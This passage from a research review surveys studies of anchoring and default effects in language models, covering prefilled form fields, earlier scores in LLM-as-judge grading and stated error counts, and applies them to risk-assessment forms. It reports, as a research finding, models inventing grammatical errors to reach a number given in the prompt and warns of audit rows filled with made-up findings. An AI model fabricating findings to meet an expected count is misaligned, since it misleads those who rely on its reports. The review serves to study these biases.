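The evidence is mixed on whether models are less prone to anchoring when they write out their reasoning before answering. The two reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested had the lowest shares of anchored questions, and reasoning helped more than the other remedies they tried. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated price negotiations in which the seller was a model instructed to use anchoring. According to Jhang's summary, the models were susceptible, as people are, but reasoning models were less so. Jhang also reports a contrary result from Lou and Sun, who found that stronger GPT models stayed anchored when told to reason step by step or to ignore the hint.

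Where possible, Kraishan varied the amount of reasoning within the same model, because comparisons between different models cannot isolate its effect. A reasoning model may also be larger, newer or better informed. Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and sampled each question ten times in each condition, making 12,350 calls to the seven models.

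The models' token use often did not follow the requested limits, which Kraishan discovered only by recording how many tokens each call used. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens under the three positive limits. GPT-5.1 averaged about 117 under all three, because the service converted the limit into a general effort setting. DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 averaged more than 1,000 tokens even when the limit was 0. Reporting only the requested limits would have greatly overstated the range of reasoning tested.

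Within the range of reasoning lengths the models produced, more reasoning didn't reliably reduce anchoring or the other five biases in the study, which included framing and loss aversion. Across all six biases, the reasoning models' answers moved slightly more than those of the matched models without reasoning, by 3% of the scale, but this could easily be chance. The comparison is most direct for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which were each tested with reasoning on and off.

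Kraishan got slightly better results by telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five questions, but by only 0.015 on average, from 0.163. Two of the seven models did not improve, and with so few questions the reduction was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

The two sides used different tasks, which may explain much of their disagreement. On a question about a pelican's weight, reasoning can help a model recall a fact or work out a plausible value from related facts. The model then has its own answer to compare with the anchor. A management estimate offers less to calculate, and a longer chain of reasoning may only build a case for a number close to the anchor, as people do according to selective accessibility theory. Kraishan did not test this explanation. Kraishan's reasoning models also wrote fairly little, averaging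 no more than about 3,400 tokens on any question, so the results don't cover much longer reasoning.

Jhang's study included one recent model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, at two reasoning settings, but at both settings it could already answer too many of the questions correctly for its results to be useful. For risk forms, it is safest to assume that turning on a model's reasoning mode will not remove an anchor's effect. Reasoning may change the ratings in other ways, as it did with the car hazards in SAFARI.

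### Where in the network an anchor acts

Some researchers have looked inside models to find where an irrelevant number, or anchor, affects the answer. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each working on the results of the ones before. In activation patching, researchers run the model with and without the anchor, then copy some of the internal values from one run into the other. If this changes the answer, those values carry part of the anchor's effect. Huang and colleagues used this method and located the effect in the early layers, though the words connected with the anchor mattered less than they had expected.

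Owusu and colleagues traced the effect in more detail in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and in the instruction-tuned versions of both. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine numbers as options. The anchor appeared in a sentence about a slot machine, and the control prompt replaced the number with a row of X's. One question had a true answer of 27 days and anchors of 15 and 49.

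All four models moved in the expected direction. Because the options run from the low anchor to the high one, the reported shifts convert to rough anchoring indices of 0.25 for Qwen and 0.34 for its instruction-trained version. The corresponding figures for Llama are only 0.08 and 0.09. Instruction training was associated with a stronger effect in Qwen but almost no change in Llama.

The researchers then measured how strongly each model preferred the correct option to the anchor's option. The anchor reduced this margin, and they looked for the parts of the network responsible. They kept a selected set of parts at the values from the run without an anchor, gave everything else its values from the anchored run, and calculated how much of the lost margin came back:

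share recovered = (margin with selected parts kept − margin with the anchor) ÷ (margin without the anchor − margin with the anchor)

Suppose the margin is 3 without the anchor and 1 with it. If keeping 5% of the parts raises the margin to 2.8, those parts recover 1.8 of the 2 points lost, or 90%.

Connections between components recovered the margin much better than whole components did, scoring 0.84 to 0.97 compared with 0.36 to 0.71 when averaged over selections of different sizes. The effect therefore seems to travel along many pathways, and there is probably no single unit that a developer could switch off to stop it. About two-thirds of the most important connections were the same for high and low anchors.

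The important connections were mostly in the early layers in the Llama family, as Huang and colleagues had found, but in the middle and later layers in the Qwen family. The important connections also changed with training. With a low anchor, the top 5% of connections in Qwen2.5-7B recovered 92% of the margin when Owusu and colleagues chose them by studying that model, but 29% when they chose them by studying its instruction-trained version. A developer who corrected anchoring inside one version of a model would have to check the correction again after further training.

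This work does not yet help decide between the first two views, because all the anchors were irrelevant. The experiment therefore cannot show whether informative numbers affect a model through the same connections. If they do, blocking those connections would also make the model worse at using a good default, much as removing the weights connected with sycophancy did in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues.

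### How design choices change the verdict

The studies so far differ in their models, questions, answer formats and measures, and each of these choices can affect the result. To see how much, Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring test, varying the model family, the general instructions, the questions, the anchor's distance from the answer, its presentation in the prompt, and the treatment of extreme answers. The anchoring indices ranged from strongly negative, where answers moved away from the anchor, to strongly positive.

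A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, depending on which versions they included in the paper. Vaccaro points out that someone could even pick three models from different families that all showed the effect and present them as a check on its robustness. Readers could not know about the versions left out. Testing another version also takes only seconds and costs pennies, and it doesn't require a new group of participants.

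The wide range alone doesn't justify dismissing the whole field, because the most extreme of 2,430 results would lie far apart even if most were similar. Two of the choices, which model to test and which question to ask, also reflect real differences that a good theory should explain. The effect of less meaningful choices, such as how to treat outliers, should worry readers more.

The choice of answer format directly affects risk forms. Owusu and colleagues repeated their test with two to nine answer options. The table shows the share of questions on which the low anchor lowered the answer and the high anchor raised it. If the anchors had no effect and the answers shifted at random, both would happen on about 25% of questions.

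| Model | 2 options | 3 options | 5 options | 9 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 86% | 76% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-trained | 38% | 40% | 42% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27% | 55% | 80% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-trained | 2% | 12% | 40% | 66% |

With nine options, the instruction-trained Qwen model showed the largest shifts of the four models. With two options, it almost never followed the expected pattern, and a high anchor lowered its average answer by 42% of the range. With three options, the high anchor still lowered the answer by 12%, and the low anchor had almost no effect. Owusu and colleagues chose nine options for their main experiment because the pattern was more stable there. That choice is reasonable for tracing a mechanism, but it makes anchoring look more regular than it would on a shorter list.

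A drop-down of "low", "medium" and "high" has three options, and many likelihood scales have five. An index from a study with typed numbers or nine choices could therefore overstate or understate the effect on such a form, or even get its direction wrong. The table can't be used to predict the effect on risk forms either, because this test used small models and its options were numbers rather than labels.

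Vaccaro recommends that, before collecting data, researchers publish their hypotheses, exact model versions, full prompts, rules for excluding answers, and the number of prompts they have already tried. Jhang published such a plan, and Kraishan finalized the questions before making any experimental calls. Anyone running a swapped-default test on a risk form could do the same. Otherwise, a team that wanted to keep its template could change the wording until the ratings stopped moving, then report only the last run.

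## Does a prefilled field act on a model as a default?

Models often keep a number that is already in a form's answer field instead of replacing it, but how often depends on the model, the task and the exact wording around the field. In one study that included newer models, defaults had no confirmed effect when the prompt described them as random. Most anchoring tests don't present this choice between keeping and replacing a number, because they put the number in the question and leave the answer field empty.

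### Two games with a number already filled in

In October 2026, Montero-Porras and colleagues reported the most direct test so far. Seven models each played the part of one of four people in two games about shared resources. In the extraction game, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a common pool. The group's reward depends on the total taken:

group reward = 2.3 × total − 0.025 × total²

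Players share the reward in proportion to the tokens they take. If everyone takes 11, each earns about 13 points, which is close to the best the group can do. If everyone takes 18, roughly the level at which no player could gain by changing alone, each earns 9. If everyone takes 26, the reward is negative and each loses about 8.

In the contribution game, each of four players starts with 50 units of money in a private account and pays between 0 and 30 into a public one. If the payments add up to at least 60, everyone keeps the money left in their private account. Otherwise everyone loses 90% of it. An equal share of the 60-unit target is 15.

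Each model made a single choice, with no earlier rounds and no feedback. Except in the baseline runs, the prompt ended with a line such as "Your extraction this round: 26" and one of four sentences about that number. The defaults were 0, 11, 18, 23, 26 and 30 in the extraction game, and 0, 15 and 30 in the contribution game. The researchers read the probability that the model gave to each possible answer instead of sampling many answers. The table shows the average net pull, which is the rise in a value's probability when it is prefilled.

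| Sentence after the prefilled number (here 26) | Extraction game | Contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| "The value 26 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| "A value of 26 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| "The system suggests 26; choose your preferred number." | 0.70 | 0.32 |

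All four sentences let the model change the number, but in the contribution game the default's average pull was almost three times as strong with the second sentence as with the third. The pull was weakest with the third sentence in both games. In the extraction game, that sentence reduced the pull of every default, including the one that was best for the group, so it didn't help models tell good defaults from bad ones.

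These results are some evidence against the idea that models keep defaults because they take them as recommendations. If that were the main reason, the fourth sentence should have had the strongest effect, because only it presents the number as a suggestion. Its effect was the same as the second sentence's in the extraction game and weaker in the contribution game. However, the suggestion comes from "the system", which is a vague source, and a named expert might have had more influence.

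Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With the first sentence, GPT-5.4 had a net pull of 0.63 in the extraction game and 0.04 in the contribution game, while Llama 3.3 70B had 0.35 and 0.97. Gemma 4 31B followed defaults in the extraction game but never in the contribution game. A model that ignores the defaults in one template might therefore copy those in another.

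### A default that no strategy recommends

Some of these defaults are worth following. In the contribution game, a player who thinks the others have also been shown 15 has a good reason to pay 15, because the group reaches its target exactly if everyone does so. In the extraction game, a default of 26 is too high for both the group and a player acting alone. Montero-Porras and colleagues included it because only the default itself could explain why a player would follow it.

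The next table gives the probability that each model answered 26 when 26 was the default. It leaves out GPT-5.4 mini, which lacks results for two of the sentences.

| Model | "Pre-selected" | "Pre-filled" | "Shown by default" | "System suggests" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
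| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.4's probability of answering 26 rose from 0.27 to 0.88 when the second sentence replaced the first. Both figures include any chance that the model would have answered 26 without a default. That chance is the same for both sentences, so the rewording alone added 0.61. Under every wording, GPT-5.1 kept the number and Llama 3.3 rejected it. The other four models could look either resistant or compliant depending on the sentence.

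This is strong evidence that a prefilled value can lead a model to a bad answer. But the researchers switched off reasoning in the GPT models and told all seven models to give only their choice. AegisShield similarly asks for five scores per threat without explanations, unlike a tool that lets the model reason about each rating first.

### From three levels to a hundred points

Montero-Porras and colleagues also ran both games with only three permitted answers, 0, 15 and 30, and left the rest of the instructions unchanged. The default's average pull was weaker in both games, whether or not the default matched the answer the model already favoured. The researchers suggest that with only three options, each is easier to justify on its own merits, so a default is less likely to change the answer.

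Part of the difference may arise because net pull cannot exceed 1 minus the probability that the model gave the value without a default. If a model answers 15 in 60% of cases with no default, prefilling 15 can add at most 0.40. With 31 options, most values start with a probability near zero, so net pull can be larger. Using a second measure that also counts movement that stops short of the default, the researchers could not confirm that the pull was weaker with three options.

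The result suggests that a model filling in a risk form would copy a prefilled "medium" less often than a prefilled 50 on a hundred-point scale. Ratings on the shorter scale would not necessarily be more accurate, because each copied value there causes a larger error. Suppose the evidence supports "medium" and the form is prefilled with "high". If the default changes the answer to "high" in 20% of cases, the average rating rises by 0.2 of a level, or 10% of the distance from low to high. On a hundred-point scale, suppose the evidence supports 50 and the form is prefilled with 70. If the default changes the answer to 70 in 50% of cases, the average rises by 10 points, which is also 10% of the scale.

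The study tested only 3 and 31 options, so its results provide little evidence about the common five-point and ten-point scales. Its options were also numbers with calculable payoffs, whereas a rating such as "medium" has no fixed meaning until the form defines it. When Owusu and colleagues varied the number of options in their anchoring test, the effect sometimes changed direction, which is another reason not to generalize from only two option counts.

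### How models compare with people

People have played the same extraction game, which allows a rough comparison. In the first round, they took an average of 14.4 tokens without a default, 19.8 with a default of 23 (63% of the way to the default), and 12.9 with a default of 11 (44% of the way). The models on average moved 59% of the way to 23 and 110% of the way to 11, slightly past it. In Montero-Porras and colleagues' comparison, models were thus much more responsive than people to the cooperative default of 11 and about equally responsive to the selfish default of 23. The effect on people faded over later rounds, but the models played only one round.

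*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) found a larger gap. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers a choice without removing any of them. The researchers gave 14 models a game that people had already played, in which the player chooses one of several baskets of prizes. A table shows how many points each type of prize is worth but hides how many of each type are in each basket. The player can pay to reveal cells of the table before choosing. In some rounds, the game first offers a default basket, which the player can accept or decline.

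People chose the basket 51% of the time when there was no default offer and 88% of the time when it was offered as the default, an increase of 37 percentage points. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose the default basket every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 Mini chose it 99% of the time. Stronger reasoning models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people.

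However, accepting the default was usually a good move in this game, because the default was the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value. The offer raised people's average earnings from 161 to 175 points, and nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179. A player who always accepted lost nothing on average. On the second view, accepting looks like sensible use of an informative default, although a model that accepts every default will also accept the bad ones.

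The team's earlier paper, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), compared rounds in which the default was the best basket with rounds in which it was not. Most of the eight older models accepted the default readily in both. People accepted it less often overall, but equally often in both kinds of round. The models' high acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that they were worse than people at spotting a bad default.

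In a better test of poor judgement, the game suggested a basket at random and revealed one of its high-value cells for free. People took the suggestion 35% of the time when it came at the start, and eight of the models took it significantly more often. People earned 171 to 174 points in rounds with suggestions, while most models earned 137 to 166. Many of those models also earned less than people in rounds without suggestions, so only part of this gap can be due to the suggestions.

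Cherep and colleagues also varied each model's reasoning effort. GPT-5 chose the default basket 99% of the time at its minimal setting. At medium effort, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet all chose it less often than people did. GPT-5's low setting cost nearly 30 times as much as its minimal setting, and its medium setting cost more than 100 times as much. Telling models to think step by step, or showing them examples of human play, did not remove their extra sensitivity.

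More reasoning did not help with every nudge. When the game made one row of cells cheaper to reveal, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely to start with that row at the higher reasoning setting, even when the row was a poor place to start. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate software through its screens, also doubts that too little thinking fully explains why nudges work. It argues that both people and agents use social information as a shortcut for judging what is appropriate or accurate. A note on a risk form that most teams choose "medium" could influence a model in this way even if it reasons at length.

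### Models that prefer change

An older test suggests the opposite. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* measured status quo bias, the tendency to favour an option because it is the current arrangement. The test described a management decision with two options and labelled one the status quo, then swapped the labels so that any real advantage of one option would cancel out. On a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive score indicates a bias towards the status quo, the 20 models averaged −0.42. Eighteen of them had negative scores, which indicates a bias towards change.

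The same models averaged 0.39 on the benchmark's anchoring test, so some influences in the prompt did affect their answers. One possible explanation is that asking a manager to choose between the current arrangement and an alternative already suggests that something needs to change. A default in a risk form may not suggest this. A row with "current rating: low, proposed rating: medium" would be closer to this test than an otherwise empty form with "low" already selected.

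The finding may also depend on the prompt. Jhang notes that Horton and colleagues found the opposite, a preference for the status quo. Jhang also notes that prompts in earlier studies often called an option the current state, selected it in advance, and implied that somebody endorsed it, all at once.

### Defaults described as random

Jhang separated these three influences in Experiment E, which used 32 everyday decisions with two options each. The model estimated the probability that one of the options was better for the person in the story. Different versions of the prompt described either that option or the other one as the status quo, as the prefilled default, or as supported by an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances. The prompt also included the information that the status quo and the default had been assigned at random and that switching cost nothing.

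The effect of a default is the model's estimate when the option was the default minus its estimate when the other option was the default. The table gives this difference in percentage points, along with the same difference for the status quo label.

| Model | Status quo label | Prefilled default | 95% interval for the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 | −1.4 | −3.1 to 0.2 |
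| gpt-oss-120b | −1.1 | 1.5 | −3.2 to 6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.6 | −0.5 | −8.9 to 6.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |

None of the planned tests confirmed an effect of the default or the status quo label. The adviser's opinion, by contrast, moved every model's answers by more than 5 points, so the models processed the extra information and used it.

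For GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the interval has no width, which happens only if the difference was zero, to within rounding, on all 32 questions. The result is much less certain for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B, whose intervals include effects of more than 5 points. If the stories gave no reason to prefer either option, a model could also have produced the zeros by answering 50% each time, which has little to do with resisting defaults.

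### Why the results differ

The studies by Montero-Porras and Jhang differ in at least four ways that could explain their results. Jhang's prompts labeled the default as random. Several of Jhang's models were newer, and some used reasoning. Jhang's models also judged what was good for somebody else instead of filling in a number of their own.

Another part of Jhang's study gives some direct evidence that the label matters. In its anchoring experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an index of 0.02 when the prompt attributed the numbers to a random generator and 0.49 when it attributed the same numbers to a reliable source. GPT-6.1 Sol had indices of −0.03 and 0.43. The label clearly affected how closely these two models followed a number, as it should on the second view, but it made little difference for gpt-oss-120b. Experiment E also had no version in which the default came without a label, so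 we can't tell from its results how much the word "random" contributed.

Model age explains less. Both gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B are older than GPT-5.4, and neither showed a clear default effect in Experiment E. Random numbers strongly moved Qwen3-8B's answers in the anchoring experiment, so its small average effect in Experiment E suggests that the task mattered, although the wide interval makes this uncertain. Among the models Montero-Porras tested, GPT-5.4 was not consistently more resistant than GPT-5.1.

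Reasoning probably explains part of the difference. The best evidence is GPT-5's behaviour in the basket game, where only the reasoning setting changed. It suggests that the large pulls in the extraction game might have shrunk if the GPT models had been able to reason first. But reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B had its reasoning mode off in Experiment E and Gemini 3.8 Flash ignored the default at both of its settings.

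The difference in the task is harder to dismiss. Montero-Porras put the default in the model's own answer, so the model could complete the task by repeating it. Jhang's default belonged to the person in the story, and the model had to fill in a blank percentage. To copy the default, the model would first have had to turn it into a higher or lower probability. That extra step may remove most of the effect even without a label.

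The label and the position of the default are therefore the two most plausible explanations, and no study has varied them separately. A simple way to separate them would be to add a fifth sentence to the extraction game saying that a random-number generator had chosen the 26. If GPT-5.1 still answered 26 almost every time, the label would have done little to reduce copying. If the default no longer affected its answers, the earlier results would look more like reliance on a number of unknown origin.

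### What a risk form adds

A likelihood field prefilled with 3 is closer to Montero-Porras's games than to Jhang's stories, because the default sits where the model's own answer should go and usually has no label. A risk form differs from both in most other respects.

The extraction game told models to make the choice they most preferred, whereas a risk rating is a judgement about a described system. A model might give up a preference more easily than a conclusion it had drawn from evidence. Research on people suggests the opposite, since anchoring is less reliable when they state preferences than when they make judgements, so it offers no simple way to correct the game results. A clear system description could make a default's effect weaker than the games suggest, while a vague one could leave the model with little else to go on.

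In the games, a player's best choice also depends on what the others do, so a default can help them settle on the same number even if nobody has any evidence for it. A default has no such use in scoring exploitability, because how easy a system is to break into doesn't depend on whether assessors give it the same score.

Each game or story also involved only one decision, while a risk register may have hundreds of fields. A model could become more likely to keep defaults after keeping the first twenty, or it could treat a whole column of 3s as placeholders. Experiments with a single choice cannot show which would happen. They also stated the default in an ordinary sentence, whereas software often passes a form to the model as named fields and values, with no sentence explaining whether the model may change them.

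## Do earlier scores and example entries carry over into the output?

Models both copy a template's values exactly, which a text search may find, and shift their ratings in response to them, which a search will miss. In one experiment, a random failing score from an earlier round lowered the average ratings of seven of eight models. In another, four of six models listed almost exactly as many errors as the prompt told them to expect, and at least one invented errors to reach the number.

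### A score from an earlier round

The experiment closest to filling in a risk form comes from *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, in which Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models grade 20 short texts. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions, five of each. Another model, GPT-5.2, had written them to be competent but not exceptional. For each text, the grading model returned JSON with a score from 0 to 5, a decision to accept or reject, a reason and a list of flags. There were three versions of the prompt:

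- The baseline had only the task, the text and the grading criteria.
- The second version added a note that the text was a revision.
- The third added the same note, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and an earlier score between 0 and 3.99.

The researchers drew the earlier scores at random, regardless of the text's quality, and did not tell the models this. Every earlier score was below the pass mark of 4, as it would be in a process that sends only failed drafts back for revision. With 100 calls at each of four randomness settings, the design needed 8 × 20 × 3 × 4 × 100 = 192,000 calls, of which about 185,000 returned a usable score. The table compares the third version with the baseline.

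| Model | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

All the score changes except the last are statistically significant. Larger models were not reliably less affected, since Claude and GPT-4.1 had the two biggest drops, and the middle-sized Llama's score changed least of the three Llama models. Gemma's average score barely changed, but its pass rate fell by almost 6 points, presumably because many of its scores were close to 4.

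The earlier score lowered the average by 0.23 even when a model's average baseline score for a text was between 3.0 and 4.5, where scores could also have risen. Some of the overall drop might come from texts that would have scored 5, since those can only lose points.

It is harder to say whether the models were wrong to lower their scores. In one sense they were, because the earlier scores were random. But a model that treats an earlier score as genuine has some reason to be stricter, since a writer whose last draft failed may have written another weak one. This is not a strong reason, because the score was for an earlier draft and the model could assess the new one directly. The same problem arises in a risk register when last year's score describes a system that the team has since changed.

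The third version of the prompt added an attempt number and a new block of fields as well as the score, so the score may not account for the whole drop. Kapetanovic and colleagues say that separating these effects would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the score. They used only failing scores, so the results don't show whether a high earlier score would raise a rating.

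The effect was weakest for code reviews, with an average drop of 0.05 compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other kinds of text. This is mildly reassuring, since code review is the task most like a security assessment. The effect may be weaker there because a model can check comments about code against the code itself. However, there were only five code reviews, and results on them differed a good deal between models.

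### Whether the size of the earlier score matters

An earlier score in the prompt lowered GPT-4.1's average score for one piece of creative writing from 5.00 to 4.36. The researchers read the probability the model gave to each possible first digit of the score. With the baseline prompt, it gave 93% to the digit 5 and 7% to the digit 4. With an earlier score in the prompt, it gave almost 100% to the digit 4, and it made practically no difference whether that score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. GPT-4.1 therefore did not behave as if it were averaging its own opinion with the earlier score, because a 1.0 would then have lowered its rating more than a 3.9.

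On this text, including an earlier score changed GPT-4.1's rating, but the size of that score made little difference. GPT-4.1 might have treated any failing score as a sign that the text could not be perfect. But the researchers chose this text because it showed a strong effect. In the same kind of test, Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version of the pattern, and the two larger Llama models showed almost no change. On a summary about relativity, the size of the earlier score did affect GPT-4.1's rating, which rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score.

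A test that only swaps one default value for another could miss the effect of a default entirely, so it also needs a run with the field empty. On the creative writing text, for example, the anchoring index would probably be close to 0, even though the earlier score lowered the text's score by 0.64 points.

### Wrong labels in a compliance check

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 real messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older model, Llama-3-8B, had labelled 219 correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 then classified the messages again, as an auditor might review last year's findings.

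On the 222 messages that the older model got wrong, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time when the prompt left out the old label. A note that this was a second attempt made little difference (23.0%). Including the old, wrong label in the prompt reduced the figure to 11.3%, about half the rate without it.

However, GPT-4.1 would have made most of its errors on these messages anyway. It gave the same wrong label as the older model 65.8% of the time without seeing that label and 81.5% of the time when it saw it, a net pull of about 0.16. The third view fits these messages well, because poor judgement caused most of the errors and the old label added some more.

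For the 219 messages that the older model had classified correctly, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels and presented it as the earlier result. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 it had classified correctly on its own, it switched to the supplied wrong label on 17, or 10.2%.

These figures measure only the harm that old labels can do, because the researchers never showed GPT-4.1 a correct old label, although half of the real ones were correct. Without any old labels, GPT-4.1 labelled 215 of the 441 messages correctly (49%), and the older model had labelled about 50% correctly. On the second view, GPT-4.1 should therefore have given the older model's labels a fair amount of weight. If the researchers had supplied all 441 real labels, the correct ones might have offset some or all of the damage.

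### Warnings and written reasoning

The researchers tried two instructions that might keep earlier scores from affecting GPT-4.1's ratings. The first was to analyse each criterion separately before scoring, and the second was to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. They tested both on the relativity summary and the compliance messages.

| Added instruction | Change in the summary's score | Wrong old labels corrected, without and with the label shown | Right answers switched to the supplied wrong label |
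|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.43 | 21.6% and 11.3% | 10.2% |
| Reason before scoring | −0.63 | 36.9% and 22.5% | 13.4% |
| Disregard earlier scores | −0.46 | 29.7% and 22.5% | 4.3% |

On the summary, neither the warning nor the instruction to reason in writing reduced the drop. With the warning, GPT-4.1's ratings no longer rose with the earlier score, but they stayed about half a point too low overall. With written reasoning, they rose by 0.51 points for each point of the earlier score, instead of 0.27.

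The warning worked better on the messages. On those that the older model had classified correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 74.4% both with and without the supplied wrong label. Reasoning roughly doubled the share of the older model's errors that GPT-4.1 corrected when it could see the wrong label. But reasoning also lowered accuracy on the other messages from 76.3% to 68.0%, even with no label in the prompt. GPT-4.1 seems to have disagreed with the older model more often when it reasoned, whether or not the older model was right.

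A short warning adds only about 6% to the text the model processes, compared with 18% for reasoning. But the tests covered one model, one summary and one set of messages, so a team can't assume that a warning will work on its own form. The warning also raised the summary's score from 4.25 to 4.50 when there was no earlier score to disregard, so it must have changed GPT-4.1's grading in some other way too.

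### An expected number of findings

A template or a request can suggest how many problems to find. An audit form may have ten numbered rows, or a manager may mention that last year's audit had twelve findings. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) tested how such a number affects proofreading. Six models looked for grammatical errors in 123 passages by learners of English. An expert annotator had found three to seven errors in each passage. The prompt either gave no number or stated that the passage contained exactly the true number of errors, two more, or two fewer.

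The table shows how many errors the models reported beyond the true number when the prompt gave no number, and how much their reports changed when the prompt gave the high number instead of the low one. The two numbers were four apart, so the anchoring index is that change divided by four.

| Model | Errors reported minus true number, no number given | Movement from low to high number | Anchoring index |
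|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | 3.74 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | 3.28 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | 3.61 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | 3.54 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The GPT and Claude models reported exactly the high number in 93% to 100% of passages. The Gemini models never did, but they missed two or three errors per passage regardless of the prompt, so their indices may be low only because they tend to report few errors.

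Models followed the number partly because the prompt stated it as a fact, but some reached it in ways that are harder to defend. In a passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. When told that there were six, it listed the same error and five others that were not in the annotator's list, including four spaces before punctuation marks and an unnecessary article. When the number was too low, models left out errors they would otherwise have reported. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 11 errors in one passage when given no number, and two when told to expect two.

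A correct number can also make a model look better than it is. A simple way to grade proofreading is to compare the reported number of errors with the true one:

count score = 2 × (smaller of the two numbers) ÷ (sum of the two numbers)

A model that lists four imaginary errors in a passage with four real ones gets a perfect count score of 1. In a second test, Yang had the models write out corrected versions of 83 passages and compared their corrections with those of two annotators. Supplying the true number of errors raised the count score by 0.22 on average, but a score based on the corrections rose by only 0.04.

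An auditor with a ten-row form faces similar pressure to fill every row, and a client who checks only that the form is full would accept invented findings. A number that is too low may do less damage to the findings that remain. When the prompt understated the number of errors, the GPT and Claude models scored higher on a measure that gives more weight to accuracy than to completeness, which suggests that they kept their better findings. In a security audit, though, the findings they dropped could include a serious weakness.

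Templates usually indicate how many entries to write less forcefully than these prompts did, and even when AegisShield requested three threats per category, GPT-4o did not always supply them. Empty rows without instructions would probably have an even weaker effect, but Yang did not test them.

### How models copy from examples

Models learn to copy early in their training because repeating earlier text is often the right way to continue a document. Researchers have traced much of this ability to parts of the network called induction heads. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next.

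A risk form has many such patterns. In AegisShield's prompt, both sample threats have an 8 in the damage potential field. When GPT-4o writes that field's name for a new threat, an induction head would make another 8 more likely, while the threat's description might make a different number more likely. The same mechanism helps the model reproduce the field names and brackets correctly, so a developer would not want to remove it.

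In *ICLEval*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured copying in open models that newer ones have long since overtaken. A model with 1.1 billion parameters reached its best score at completing a repeated string of characters within the first 10 billion of its 3 trillion training tokens. A harder task was to find the value for a particular key in a list of key-value pairs. Accuracy fell when the list contained more keys that looked alike, and one common mistake was to return the value of a different key. A long risk register repeats the same field names in every row, so a weak model could copy a score from the wrong row.

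Copying can also affect the choice between labels. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three biases from earlier research on prompts with examples: models favour the label that is most common among the examples (majority bias), the label of the last examples (recency bias), and words that were frequent in their training data (common-token bias). A template with sample rows rated high, high and low could therefore push a model towards "high" through majority bias and towards "low" through recency bias.

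*Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024) uses "copy bias" for a narrower idea, a wrong answer that matches the answer to one of the examples. In one task, the model has to count vowels. If the examples are New York (2) and Lyon (1) and the question is Florida (3), an answer of 1 or 2 counts as a copying error. Most of the errors that three small, old models made on three simple language tasks were of this kind. Setting a few of a model's internal weights to zero reduced copying errors and improved its results on a range of other tasks.

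### Newer tests of example entries

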